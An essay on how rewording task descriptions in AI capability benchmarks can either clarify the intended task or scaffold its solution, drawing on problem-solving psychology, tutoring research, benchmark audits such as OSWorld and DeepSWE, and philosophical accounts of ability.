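# The Boundary Between Clarifying a Task and Scaffolding Its Solution in Capability Tests

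## What a task description tells the solver

A capability test gives an AI system a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Evaluators treat the count as evidence of a skill, such as planning, programming or operating a computer. The system works from a task description, meaning everything it receives about the task, including the text, the stated rules, and any files or examples. When the description is unclear, the system can fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill.

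A comprehension failure occurs when the solver attempts something other than the intended task because it misread the description. Evaluators usually discover this by reading the transcript, the record of what the solver wrote and did, after a failed attempt. They then rewrite the instructions and run the test again, and the score goes up.

When a model scores higher after a task description is reworded, the rise has two possible causes. The new wording may have clarified the task by stating what to do or what the rules allow, without doing any of the work under test. Or it may have scaffolded the solution by doing part of that work, for instance by naming a method or breaking the problem into steps. One sentence can do both, and the higher score alone doesn't show which happened, so it isn't enough to conclude that the model could do the task all along.

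In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates a desktop computer. They had a language model read each task's grading script and rewrite the instruction to mention whatever the script checks. They told it to add only missing details and not to write a step-by-step procedure. Average success rose from 57.6% to 68.1% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 50.8% to 55.5% for Kimi 2.5.

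One of their tasks originally asked the model to add an entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, taken from Google Scholar, to an existing spreadsheet. The rewritten version specifies the "All" figures for his citation counts, which settles a real ambiguity. It also gives the web address of his profile, identifies the first publication listed there as the one to enter as his most cited, and specifies which page to open for the PDF link. Those additions remove some of the searching and clicking, which is much of what a computer-use benchmark is meant to test. The researchers present the example as a successful clarification. Their checking procedure did include a flag for rewrites that "gave away the solution", but the averages do not separate how much each kind of addition contributed to GPT-5's ten-point gain.

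### Problem spaces

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when studying people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving by writing programs that imitated it, needed to distinguish a problem from a solver's understanding of it. *Human Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1971) uses "task environment" for the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, and "problem space" for the way a particular solver represents the task in order to work on it. In a comprehension failure, the solver's problem space does not match the task environment.

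VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, lists the minimum a solver must get from the instructions for a simple puzzle: the starting state, the moves that change one state into another, and a test for whether a state counts as a solution. These three make up the problem space. To search it, the solver also needs some knowledge of which move to try next. The description normally leaves that choice to the solver. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, writing about a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, similarly tells task writers to state the end result they want and leave the method to the model.

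Simon and Newell's own example shows how much knowing the next move can be worth. The solver has to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT becomes a correct sum, and is told that D is 5. That leaves 362,880 ways of assigning nine digits to nine letters. Someone trying five a minute would need about a month, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They work on whichever column is most constrained. In the right-hand column 5 + 5 makes T zero and carries a 1, the carry narrows another column, and so on until very little is left to guess. Nothing in the instructions mentions columns. A sentence recommending the most constrained column first would leave the starting state, the moves and the goal exactly as they were, and would remove most of the difficulty. (The customary hint that D is 5 is already a piece of the answer, printed as part of the question.)

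Simon and Newell thought there was plainly still something worth testing once the problem space is fully specified. A person who has just solved a puzzle already has the right problem space for the next one of its kind, yet does not find it trivial.

The division is less clean in the other direction, because a good representation can itself be the solution. Simon and Newell describe a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants and ask how to arrange the pairings so as to play the fewest matches. Searching through the possible draws is hopeless, but a solver who notices that every match eliminates exactly one player sees at once that any draw takes 108 matches. That observation solves the problem even though it only restates the rules and doesn't suggest a move or a method.

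### How people read instructions

VanLehn gave two people a puzzle about three men who weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds and must cross a river in a boat that holds 200. A nine-year-old girl understood it within about twenty seconds and solved it in two minutes. A sixty-year-old man immediately answered that it would take two trips, because the men weighed 400 pounds in total and the boat held 200. When asked how the boat got back after the first trip, he supposed there was a system of ropes. The experimenter then told him to assume that someone had to row it back, and his problem space became much like the girl's.

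His first answer was purely a failure of comprehension, since his arithmetic was right but he was solving a different problem. The added sentence gave him a rule about the moves and left all of the planning to him.

It is harder to say whose fault the misreading was. The instructions never mention rowing back, though the girl inferred it. Evaluators of AI systems have to settle such cases by rule, and *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) includes one set of rules in its guide for reviewers. The task is at fault if the model would have to guess what the tests check. The model is at fault if it misreads or forgets a clearly stated requirement, or if it fails to use a standard technique that the prompt reasonably takes for granted. Cases like the boat depend on what counts as reasonable.

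In 1974, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied how one person read a puzzle with instructions that are hard to follow. In VanLehn's account, the text describes a tea ceremony at which a host performs five tasks for two guests. Anyone present may ask another, "Honored Sir, may I perform this onerous task for you?" By the end, all the tasks must have passed from the host to the senior guest. The solver read the text many times before making a move, working out first the objects, then the relations among them, then the legal moves. He took the question as an offer to do a favour, which would leave the task with whoever already had it. He gave up that reading only when he noticed that the goal required tasks to be transferred and that none of his moves could transfer them. The goal helped him correct his reading of the rules, which is a reason to state the goal precisely even when the rules seem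 to be the problem.

His case also shows that people start solving a problem before they finish understanding it. VanLehn goes further and points to statements that belong equally to both activities. Suppose a puzzle says that Al is bigger than Carl and Bob is smaller than Carl, then asks who is smallest. A solver who remarks that it must be one of the three seems to be taking in the question, while a solver who remarks that it can't be Carl, because Bob is smaller, has nearly answered it. Formally the two remarks are alike, since each only adds a true statement. This matters for anyone who defends an addition to a task description on the ground that it only spells out what the description already implied, because a well-specified puzzle also implies its answer.

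### Scaffolding in teaching

The word "scaffolding" came into this area from research on how adults help children. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied a tutor helping young children to build a wooden pyramid. They used the word for help that lets a learner do what he could not yet do unassisted: the adult takes charge of the parts that are beyond the child, who can then concentrate on the rest. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, lists the six kinds of help they identified:

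- gaining the child's interest
- reducing the number of choices open to the child
- keeping the child aimed at the goal
- pointing out the features that matter
- controlling frustration
- demonstrating a solution

The list includes both clarification and help with the work. Reminding a child what the finished pyramid should look like clarifies the task, while reducing the options makes some of the choices for the child.

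In teaching, none of this is a fault, because the tutor means to take the help away. Stone describes a 1978 follow-up experiment by Wood and two other colleagues, in which an adult helped 32 three-year-olds with a block puzzle, using five levels of help that ran from vague to explicit. The children were then scored on how well they did the puzzle alone. The best results came from a group for which the adult had moved up or down a level depending on how the child managed the previous piece, but this is hard to interpret because nobody had measured how well the children could do the puzzle beforehand. A capability test usually has no unaided attempt at the end, so whatever the help contributed stays in the score.

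Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, complained that educational researchers had stretched the term "scaffolding" until its meaning was unclear, partly by applying it to features of teaching software. AI engineers have since given it another sense, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes, offers it tools and carries out its actions. "Harness" is a better name for that software, because "scaffolding" implies that it does some of the tested work, which it may or may not do.

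### Three blocks and five sentences

Additions of about the same length can have different effects on a task, as a small planning problem shows. Blocks A and B sit on a table, and block C sits on A. The solver may move one block at a time and must build a tower, "A, B, C", which is meant to have A on B and B on C. The shortest solution has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Suppose a model fails, and the evaluator adds these sentences one at a time.

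1. Write each move as the name of a block followed by the place it goes.
2. Only a block with nothing on it may move.
3. At the end, A must stand on B and B on C.
4. Put every block on the table first, then build the tower from the bottom up.
5. Start by moving C.

The sentence about notation tells the model how to report a plan but doesn't help it find one. Without that sentence, a model can find the right three moves and still lose the point because the grading program cannot read them. The scoring guide in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reserves its worst mark for cases like this, where the reasoning was correct but the format caused the failure. The evaluator can still give away the first move of the answer by illustrating the notation with "for example, C table".

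The rule about clear blocks is part of the definition of a move. A solver who doesn't know it might propose putting B onto C, then sliding A out from the bottom of the pile and setting it on top. That two-move plan would work only if the rule didn't apply. A solver who knows the rule can identify the three legal opening moves (C to the table, C onto B, B onto C), but the rule doesn't indicate which to prefer.

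Stating the exact goal also saves the solver from guessing what "A, B, C" means. The phrase could equally describe a tower read from the bottom, with C on B and B on A. Building that tower also takes three moves and begins with the same move, so a solver who reads the phrase that way shows just as much planning ability but gets no credit.

Even with these three additions, the solver still has to do all the planning. The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and the seemingly natural approach of achieving one and then the other forces the solver to undo the first part, whichever it is. A solver who starts with A on B moves C aside and puts A on B, but then B cannot go onto C until A comes off again. A solver who starts with B on C needs only one move, but this leaves A under two blocks. Gerald Sussman described this difficulty in the early 1970s, when it defeated planning programs that dealt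 with one goal at a time.

"Put every block on the table first" removes the trap. It is a method hint, an addition that names a way to reach the answer, and it works for any number of blocks in any arrangement. How much it gives away depends on what the evaluator counts as success. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992) that finding some plan for problems of this kind is easy, while finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. The hint is therefore a complete method if any valid plan passes, but it can mislead the solver if only the shortest does. For example, swapping the top two blocks of a ten-block tower takes four moves, but a solver following the hint would use eighteen.

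The hint "Start by moving C" gives part of the answer to this problem and doesn't help with the next one. A solver who has understood the advice to clear everything onto the table learns nothing new from it, since C is the only block not already there. If the score rises again when the evaluator adds this hint, the model had probably been failing to apply a method it had already been told.

### The tested skill

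If the test is meant to measure planning, the first three sentences are clarifications and the last two are scaffolding. The same sentences would switch categories if the test had a different construct, which is test theorists' term for the skill evaluators want the score to be evidence of.

If the evaluator wants to know whether a model can carry out a stated procedure on fifty blocks without error, the table-first sentence is the task, and a description without it would be defective. If the test is instead a game whose players must discover the rules by trying things, telling them that only a clear block may move gives away what they were supposed to find. In some interactive benchmarks, stating the goal does too. Hayes and Simon chose the tea ceremony because they wanted to watch someone struggle with difficult instructions. Explaining that asking for a task transfers it would have defeated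 the purpose of their study, even though the puzzle itself would have stayed the same.

When people dispute whether a task is underspecified, meaning that a competent solver would have to guess what is wanted, Bercovich suggests adding the disputed information. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, Bercovich concludes that it was only testing whether the model knew a one-sentence fact. The check is useful, but evaluators can't tell whether the added sentence clarified the task or did part of it unless they have decided which skill the task is meant to test. For example, telling a solver to clear the table first might make the block problem just as easy, but that sentence would supply the planning the problem was meant to test.

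## Making clear which answers count as correct

After evaluators decide which skill a test should measure, they must also decide which answers to each item will pass. Those answers form the item's target. The solver sees only the item's description, and an unclear description fits more than one target. On the simplest account, a clarification rules out the targets the evaluator did not intend, without helping the solver find an answer that belongs to the intended one.

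### Targets as sets

Suppose a task reads: "Divide eight cards, numbered 1 to 8, into two hands with the same total." The cards add up to 36, so each hand must come to 18. Four divisions into equal hands work:

E = {1278 | 3456, 1368 | 2457, 1458 | 2367, 1467 | 2358}

Three more work if one hand may have three cards and the other five:

A = E ∪ {378 | 12456, 468 | 12357, 567 | 12348}

The instruction leaves open whether the hands must be the same size, so it fits both A, which allows any sizes, and E, which requires equal ones. If D is this description and R(D) is the set of targets that fit it, then R(D) = {A, E}. An evaluator who intends E can add "Each hand must have four cards", which reduces the set to {E}. In general, an addition c clarifies a description D if R(D + c) is smaller than R(D) and still contains the intended target.

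By contrast, a method hint such as "Pair the cards so that each pair adds up to 9, then put two pairs in each hand" leads directly to three of the four divisions in E. It does not change R(D), because the method is consistent with either rule about sizes. A solver who follows it will pass under both rules without learning which one the evaluator intended.

Some misreadings don't lead to wrong answers. Every member of E is also in A, so a solver who wrongly assumes that the hands must be equal is not penalized. A solver who wrongly assumes that they can be unequal may answer 378 | 12456 and fail. Failed attempts therefore reveal only some misreadings, and a benchmark can look clearer than it is if models habitually assume the stricter rule.

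### Hints and limited solvers

The account still has to explain what "no help in finding a member" means. Help can't just mean new information, because a well-specified puzzle already implies its answers. A perfect reasoner who knew the four-card rule would instantly see everything that follows from it, so it would learn nothing from the pairing hint, or even from being shown one of the answers.

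An addition can follow from the description and still be a clarification rather than a hint. Suppose the description included the four-card rule but the model overlooked it. Repeating the rule at the end plainly clarifies the task, even though it gives a perfect reasoner nothing new. A criterion that counted additions as hints if they follow from the description, and as clarifications if they don't, would put the repeated rule in the same class as the printed answer.

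They differ in what they do for a solver with limited attention, memory and time. Let a be the chance that a given solver aims at the intended target, s the chance that it finds a member when it does, and m the chance that an answer aimed at some other target happens to pass. Then:

chance of passing = a × s + (1 − a) × m

A clarification raises a without changing s, while scaffolding raises s. Suppose a model reads the card puzzle each way half the time. It finds a division that satisfies its own reading 80% of the time, and is equally likely to choose any division that does. When it aims at A, four of the seven possible divisions pass, so m is about 46% and the overall pass rate is about 63%. Adding the four-card sentence raises the pass rate to 80%, entirely by correcting the misreading. Adding the pairing hint instead raises it to nearly 100%, but leaves the model as unsure about the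 rule as before.

Defining s this way also keeps a rule from counting as help with the work just because it narrows the search. There are 127 ways to divide eight cards into two hands, but only 35 if each hand has four. Someone guessing at random would hit a member of E about 3% of the time without the four-card rule and about 11% with it. But a solver that has understood the task already considers only those 35, so the rule doesn't change its chance of success.

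Both a and s depend on the solver, so the same sentence can be scaffolding for one model and no help to another that always tries pairing without it. Separating the three quantities requires further experiments.

### A leaf model with several defensible answers

Koutian Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* describes a dispute over a scientific benchmark task in which AI agents had to build a model of how a leaf exchanges carbon dioxide with the air. Such a model has two parts that depend on each other. One computes the rate of photosynthesis from the light, the temperature and the carbon dioxide inside the leaf. The other uses that rate to compute how far the leaf's pores open, which controls how much carbon dioxide gets in. The program has to find values that satisfy both.

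A reviewer asked whether the agents were failing for the right reason. To find out, Wu's own AI agent altered the reference solution, trying a different Michaelis constant (a measure of how readily an enzyme binds its raw material), a different formula for light-driven electron transport, and a different starting slope for C4 plants such as maize. Wu says that some of these choices were defensible in plant physiology and that the checker rejected some of them by a wide margin, but cites no outside physiologist. If Wu is right, the task description allowed several correct answers, one for each defensible set of choices, and the checker accepted only one.

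Wu refused to put the constants in the instructions, arguing that this would turn a scientific task into a programming exercise that current agents would finish at once. Wu instead proposed naming the model family, a Collatz-style photosynthesis model coupled to a Ball-Berry model of the leaf's pores, in the tradition of the climate modellers' CLM or of Bonan. The instructions would leave out the constants and equations, and the agents would keep their internet access. Wu also proposed correcting a false statement about the input data and stating whether the light figures were already in the form the model uses. A leaf absorbs only part of the light that falls on it, so a solver who guesses wrong about the light figures can get all the physiology right and still produce the wrong numbers.

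Wu calls a task hard if an expert has to work to pass it, and valid if an expert who reasons correctly can pass it. The original task was hard but not valid. Adding the constants would have made it valid but, in Wu's view, no longer hard. Naming the family instead is supposed to make the task valid and keep it hard.

Whether naming the model clarifies the task depends on what the checker compares answers with. Wu's checker compared them with the output of one model, so which model to use was part of the question. If the checker had used measurements from real leaves, any model that came close enough would have passed. Choosing a good model would then have been part of the work, and naming one would have been a hint about the method.

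Even with the checker as it was, naming the equation family may have spared the solver some work that takes expertise. Wu writes that "The hard part is knowing which equation lives in this world", and counts recognising the relevant literature among the things a scientist must be able to do. Perhaps a plant physiologist could already have recognised the Collatz family from the inputs and units, in which case the repair removed the need to do so. If several families fitted equally well, no expert could have identified the right one, so the name gave away nothing that expertise could have supplied. Wu's agent eventually recognised the family, but it had been working with the reference solution, so this doesn't show that a solver could have recognised it from the question. A better check would be to give the original description to several plant physiologists separately and see whether they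 choose the same family.

Naming the model also gives an agent with internet access a term to search for. The agent can then look for a published version instead of working out which model to build, which is harder. It must still find the constants, join the model's two halves, handle different kinds of plant and nighttime conditions, and get the calculation to converge. Wu thinks failures at these steps are the ones worth measuring.

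Wu planned to run the agents again after the repair but reports no second run. If the agents passed easily, Wu intended to conclude that the task had never tested science, only the ability to cope with an underspecified prompt. But they would also pass easily if recognising the family had been the scientific part and the repair had removed the need for it.

### The uniqueness rule

Wu concludes from the case that, in general, solvers should get only enough context to make the target unique. This rule is good for finding defects because it directs attention to what the solver cannot know, but it needs some care in use.

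"Unique" has to mean that the task defines one set of correct answers, which may have many members. The card puzzle is clear even though it has four correct answers. An evaluator who insisted on a single correct answer would have to add arbitrary conditions or reject other correct answers.

"As little as possible" refers to how much of the tested work the addition does, not to its number of words. Printing the constants would also have made the leaf task's target unique, and a constant is often shorter than the name of a model family, but printing them would have done more of the tested work.

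A name can also be ambiguous, because a lineage of models may include several published versions with different constants. The name is then enough to specify the answer only if the versions' outputs agree to within the checker's tolerance. The task writer can check this by running the alternatives against the checker, as Wu's agent did before the repair.

### A flag with two readings

Evaluators can also handle an ambiguity by accepting every reasonable reading. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a case where thirty programs pass or fail depending on this choice. Their tool, TestJack, examines programs that have already passed a coding benchmark's hidden tests. It writes new tests from the task description, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and looks for programs that fail them.

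One of the tasks comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, and concerns log windows in Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces. A log window can scroll automatically as new lines arrive. The task is to keep the user's place after they scroll away from the newest lines, and it includes a flag called "is_following_end". The description requires that, when automatic scrolling is on, new lines move the view only if the window is already following the end. It never defines the flag, which might indicate whether the view is at the end or whether the window will follow new lines.

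| Automatic scrolling | View at the end | Flag, if it reports position | Flag, if it reports following |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | yes | true | true |
| on | no | false | false |
| off | yes | true | false |
| off | no | false | false |

The readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off and the view is at the end. The reference solution follows the second reading. DeepSWE's official tests check the flag's starting value only with automatic scrolling on, so they accept both readings. TestJack added a test that opens an empty log with automatic scrolling off and requires the flag to be false. All thirty programs reported true and failed this test.

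Yao and colleagues blamed the description for the failures, not the models. If DeepSWE's hidden tests had included that check, the benchmark would have recorded thirty failures of programming ability. Other benchmarks have included checks for things the solver was never told. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 18.8% of 138 audited problems in that coding benchmark had tests for functionality missing from the description. The audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently.

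The proposed repair adds a sentence defining the flag as true when automatic scrolling is on and the view is at the end, and an example for the disputed case. The definition is almost word for word a line of the reference solution, but it still seems to be a clarification, because the solver still has to build all the scrolling behaviour, which is what the task is about. The description could equally stay as it is, provided the tests keep accepting both readings.

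A second DeepSWE task involves a monitoring program that declares a service recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. With the number set at two, the reference solution resets its counter before reporting the recovery and so reports 0, while all seven programs that TestJack examined reported 2. Resetting the counter before or after the report makes sense, and nothing in the description favours either order.

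Yao and colleagues use such cases to develop an account of underspecification that depends on the reader. A program must do whatever the description states, but it need not copy incidental choices in the reference solution. Implied requirements are harder to determine, because what a text implies depends on the reader's background knowledge. A description is underspecified if the author takes any requirement to be implied that the reader cannot infer.

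Nobody can observe I(reader) directly, so the researchers used the tested models as readers. They count a model as skipping a requirement if most of its otherwise passing programs fail the test for that requirement. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, the researchers call it ambiguous and fault the description. By this measure, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks had at least one ambiguous requirement. The researchers acknowledge that models can skip a requirement they have recognised, perhaps because training gives no credit for untested behaviour or because the harness instructions call for minimal changes. They also acknowledge that several models may share the same misreading.

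### Requirements a professional would infer

Working out what a client or colleague left unsaid is a large part of professional skill, and a task description that spells everything out doesn't test it. The uniqueness rule nevertheless counts anything the solver has to guess as a defect.

A model might be asked to write a small version-control program, which records successive versions of the files in a project folder. The task description covers every command, and the model's program carries them all out correctly, but it also overwrites files outside the project folder if someone gives it the wrong path. An experienced developer would have prevented that without being asked. Testing for it seems unfair if the description doesn't mention it. But if the evaluator adds this and every similar precaution to the description, the task tests whether the model can follow a long list of instructions,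 and the evaluator doesn't learn whether it would have foreseen the danger.

I find this persuasive for some tests, and it changes the bookkeeping.

When inference is part of the tested skill, the test measures both a and s, so an addition that raises a does part of the task for the model.

It also undermines the use of models as readers. If most models overlook the precaution about outside files, then under the majority rule the precaution counts as ambiguous and the description counts as flawed. That would excuse the models where they are weakest. For a test of this skill, the readers have to be human developers. If nearly all of them include the precaution unprompted, the description is not flawed for omitting it.

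*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Xiaojun Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 problems from contests in which teams turn an open-ended situation into a mathematical model and a recommendation. The solver gets the original problem, its data files and a template with the names and types of the answer fields. The researchers deliberately leave out modelling hints, suggested methods and any indication of which fields affect the score, because they want the solver to handle the whole problem, including deciding which numbers matter.

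Contest problems have no single right answer, so the benchmark compares each submission with every available prize-winning paper that reports the relevant quantity, 94 papers in all, and averages the results. Solvers therefore don't have to guess one team's assumptions, but a defensible answer can still score poorly. On a problem about momentum in tennis, ten of the eleven winning papers found support for momentum and one did not. A solver who agrees with the majority scores 0.909 and one who agrees with the other paper scores 0.091, although judges gave a top award to papers reaching each conclusion. If the benchmark accepted any answer found in a winning paper, both solvers would earn full marks. The researchers exclude this problem from their headline rankings.

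A problem in the same benchmark, about tourism in Juneau, Alaska, includes a sustainability score but leaves its range unspecified. The reference answer was about 1, while one agent used a scale from 0 to 100 and said so in its answer. Wu and colleagues concluded that the agent was not wrong and that the template should have fixed the range. Skill at modelling helps a solver choose a method, but not guess which scale the author had in mind. Elsewhere in the benchmark, dropping two measures with incompatible units raised every model's score, by between 0.05 and 2.62 percentage points.

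OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on what happens when a model gets less context. The paper's 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, and each has a request and usually some reference files. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Graders rated about 89% of the requests as well specified. For the experiment, the researchers wrote shorter versions that left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. These averaged 42% of the original length in tokens, the word fragments that models process. GPT-5 did worse on them, and the researchers report that it struggled to work out the missing context.

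The result supports the view that complete requests hide a real weakness, but it doesn't show how large the weakness is. The cuts removed several kinds of help at once, including format details, which clarify the target, and advice on how to approach the problem, which is a method hint. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing scaffolding in the original requests. The experiment also collected only GPT-5's attempts at the short versions, not professionals' attempts, so it doesn't show which of the missing details a competent person would have inferred.

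By February 2026, the best model matched or beat the human expert on 74% of GDPval comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even much higher scores would not imply that AI could take over whole jobs, because GDPval's tasks are so self-contained. They contrast it with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. Its instructions are also self-contained, but the relevant files sit among others about unrelated clients and unfinished projects. The model therefore has to find the context it needs, but there is little doubt about what it has to produce.

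Brand and Burnham also point out that people at work can settle requirements by talking with a client, which none of these benchmarks allows. An evaluator could supply a second model that has the full requirements and answers questions about them. The solver would then get help with the gap about outside files only if it noticed the gap and asked. The second model would have to answer only the question asked, because volunteering another requirement would point out a gap the solver should have to notice itself.

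## Naming a method of solution

A model that knows which answers will pass still has to find one. An evaluator who adds "use induction" or "clear the table first" has given it information about where to look. If the model then succeeds, whether it already had the ability before the hint depends on what it means to be able to do something, which philosophers have argued about since Hume.

### Opening a safe

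Hume's answer, which G. E. Moore took up in 1912, is now called the conditional analysis. On this analysis, a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. It suits testing because failures by people who weren't trying don't count against their ability. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines Ginger on a basketball court, with a 50% chance of taking a shot and a 10% chance of making any shot she takes. The chance that she scores is 5%, but the chance that she can make the shot seems to be 10%. In the terms of the card puzzle, a (the chance of aiming at the intended target) is 50%, s (the chance of success when aiming at it) is 10%, and m is zero. The conditional analysis equates ability with s. On this view, misunderstanding the task is a way of not trying, and a clarification gets the solver to try.

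A method hint changes what the solver tries. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe, but she would succeed if she tried to dial 448-961-5237, since she can turn a dial. Anyone who argues that Maisy can open the safe because she would succeed if she tried the right numbers has included the combination in the description of the attempt. An evaluator who replaces "solve this problem" with "carry out these steps" likewise includes the method of solution in the description of the task.

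Schwarz thinks that "can" has two senses here. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because something within her power would open it, but she can't open it "transparently", because she doesn't know what that something is. Her effective ability is trivial, but not all effective abilities are. Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. If someone asks him for Eddie's favourite, he won't know what to play until they name it, and then he plays it. Naming the piece takes a few words, but learning to play it took years of practice. Maisy and Charley both lack only information, but once they have it, Charley's success is good evidence of skill, while Maisy's is evidence of almost nothing.

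*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) compares two dart players, an expert named Smith and a small child named Susie. Neither knows that the darts are slightly heavier than usual. It sounds true that Smith can hit the bullseye and just has to compensate for the weight, but the same remark doesn't sound true of Susie, because nothing she could try would reliably work. A hint about the weight would help Smith a great deal and Susie hardly at all, so Smith's improved score would still mostly reflect expertise.

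Mandelkern and colleagues also revise the conditional analysis. The simple version wrongly implies that David can't breathe normally, because he stops breathing normally when he tries to. They propose instead that a person can do something if trying some action available to her would bring it about. On this version, David can breathe normally because he can work on a paper, and he breathes normally while he does so.

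However, if other actions can count in place of the goal, the safe problem returns, because dialling 448-961-5237 is also an action. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore usually count an action as available only if the person knows that it leads to the goal. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and may push one. The seventh button wins and she can push it, but it would be odd to say that she is able to win. A bystander who knows which button wins can still truthfully say that she is able to win and just has to push the seventh. Mandelkern and colleagues treat the bystander's statement as a second, objective reading of the same words, which ignores the limits of Lizzie's information. An evaluator who has the reference solution is in the bystander's position and may find it hard to see how little information the solver had.

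The condition about knowledge should not be too strict. In *Lewis's Nihil Obstat*, a blog post on the philosopher David Lewis, Schwarz points out that someone who wrongly believes a door is locked can still open it. She knows what she would do if it were unlocked. A model that declares a problem hopeless and stops may be in the same state, and telling it that the problem has a solution would not name a method.

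### A definition of ability for models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They take a model to be the mathematical function its trained parameters compute. They treat the prompt as one of the background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects vases for forgeries. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries", across a range of queries.

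To count as trying to do X, a model only needs to produce output that is best explained by its aiming at X. An evaluator checks this by changing the input in ways that matter to X, which should change the output, and in ways that don't, which should not. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and scores the rest.

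The definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so evaluators may look for the best prompt for each model, and Harding and Sharadin recommend doing so. They acknowledge the risk that a model might succeed by repeating what the prompt told it, but they reply that such a model isn't trying to do X, so the evaluator will discard its outputs.

That reply works when the prompt contains the answer, but the trying condition doesn't exclude a hint about the method. Their own example is a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right number, but it still gives 57 when 23 is changed to 24, so it wasn't adding. Suppose the prompt instead says "Add the units, carry if necessary, then add the tens." Now the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. The model is trying to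 add and succeeds, so under the definition it has the ability to add.

Harding and Sharadin say nearly as much about chain-of-thought prompts, which get a model to write out intermediate steps, often by showing it worked examples. They think these prompts don't affect whether the model tries, only how often it succeeds when it tries. The prompts therefore increase s, the quantity that scaffolding raises, and under their definition the whole increase counts as the model's own ability.

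An evaluator can miss that a prompt contains the answer if they change the original query instead of the finished prompt. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any rule that turns a query into an input. Such a rule could work out the sum and append it, producing "What is 23 + 34? The answer is 57." If the evaluator changes the query to 24 + 34 and applies the rule again, the prompt ends with 58 and the model can pass by copying. To detect this, the evaluator has to change 23 to 24 in the finished prompt and leave "The answer is 57" as it is, so that copying gives the wrong answer.

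The same trick sorts some of the hints for the three-block problem. If the hint "Start by moving C" is kept but the starting position is changed so that C should stay where it is, a model that relies on the hint will go wrong. The hint "Put every block on the table first" still works after any such change.

Whether the definition is too generous depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator worried about misuse may only care whether a model can carry out a dangerous procedure after a user explains it. That evaluator is right to count success with a method hint, just as it was right to supply the table-first rule in a test of carrying out procedures. Evaluators who gave models the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle were also testing execution. But if choosing a method is part of the skill being tested, the prompt must not name the method.

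Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all tests of a model can reasonably count as part of the model. That convention could cover advice that accompanies every problem, but advice that someone selects for one problem after reading it would need a separate justification.

### Two hints at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for school students, who must write complete proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a harness that has a language model work on each problem in repeated rounds. The model writes a solution, tries to improve it, and then checks its own work, listing errors and gaps. It revises the solution to address them and repeats the cycle. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. Huang and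 Yang turned off web search, code and other tools.

In their earliest experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problems 3, 4 and 5 without hints. They told it to use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They guessed that such general advice "reduce[s] the computational search space" without giving insight into the particular problem. Later they deleted the two hints, changed nothing else in the code, and obtained correct proofs of both problems using more computation. They concluded that the hints mainly improved efficiency. Their final version reports hint-free proofs of the first five problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and keeps the hinted proofs in an appendix. The main result, five problems out of six, therefore doesn't depend on whether the hints were acceptable.

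Problem 1 illustrates how much the instruction "use induction" gives away. It concerns the triangular array of points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. A line is "sunny" if it is not horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. The task is to find how many of n distinct lines can be sunny if together they pass through every point of the array. For every n of 3 or more, the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3.

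A short proof by induction starts from the edge of the triangle, which contains 3n − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of these points, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n > 3, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side. No side is sunny, so removing that line leaves the number of sunny lines unchanged, and the remaining n − 1 lines cover the array for n − 1. Repeating this step reduces every larger case to n = 3, which a solver can check by hand.

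The hint is to look for a way to get from n to n − 1. The solver still has to find the edge, the count of points and the case n = 3. A trained contestant who reads "Let n ≥ 3 be a given integer" will probably think of induction anyway.

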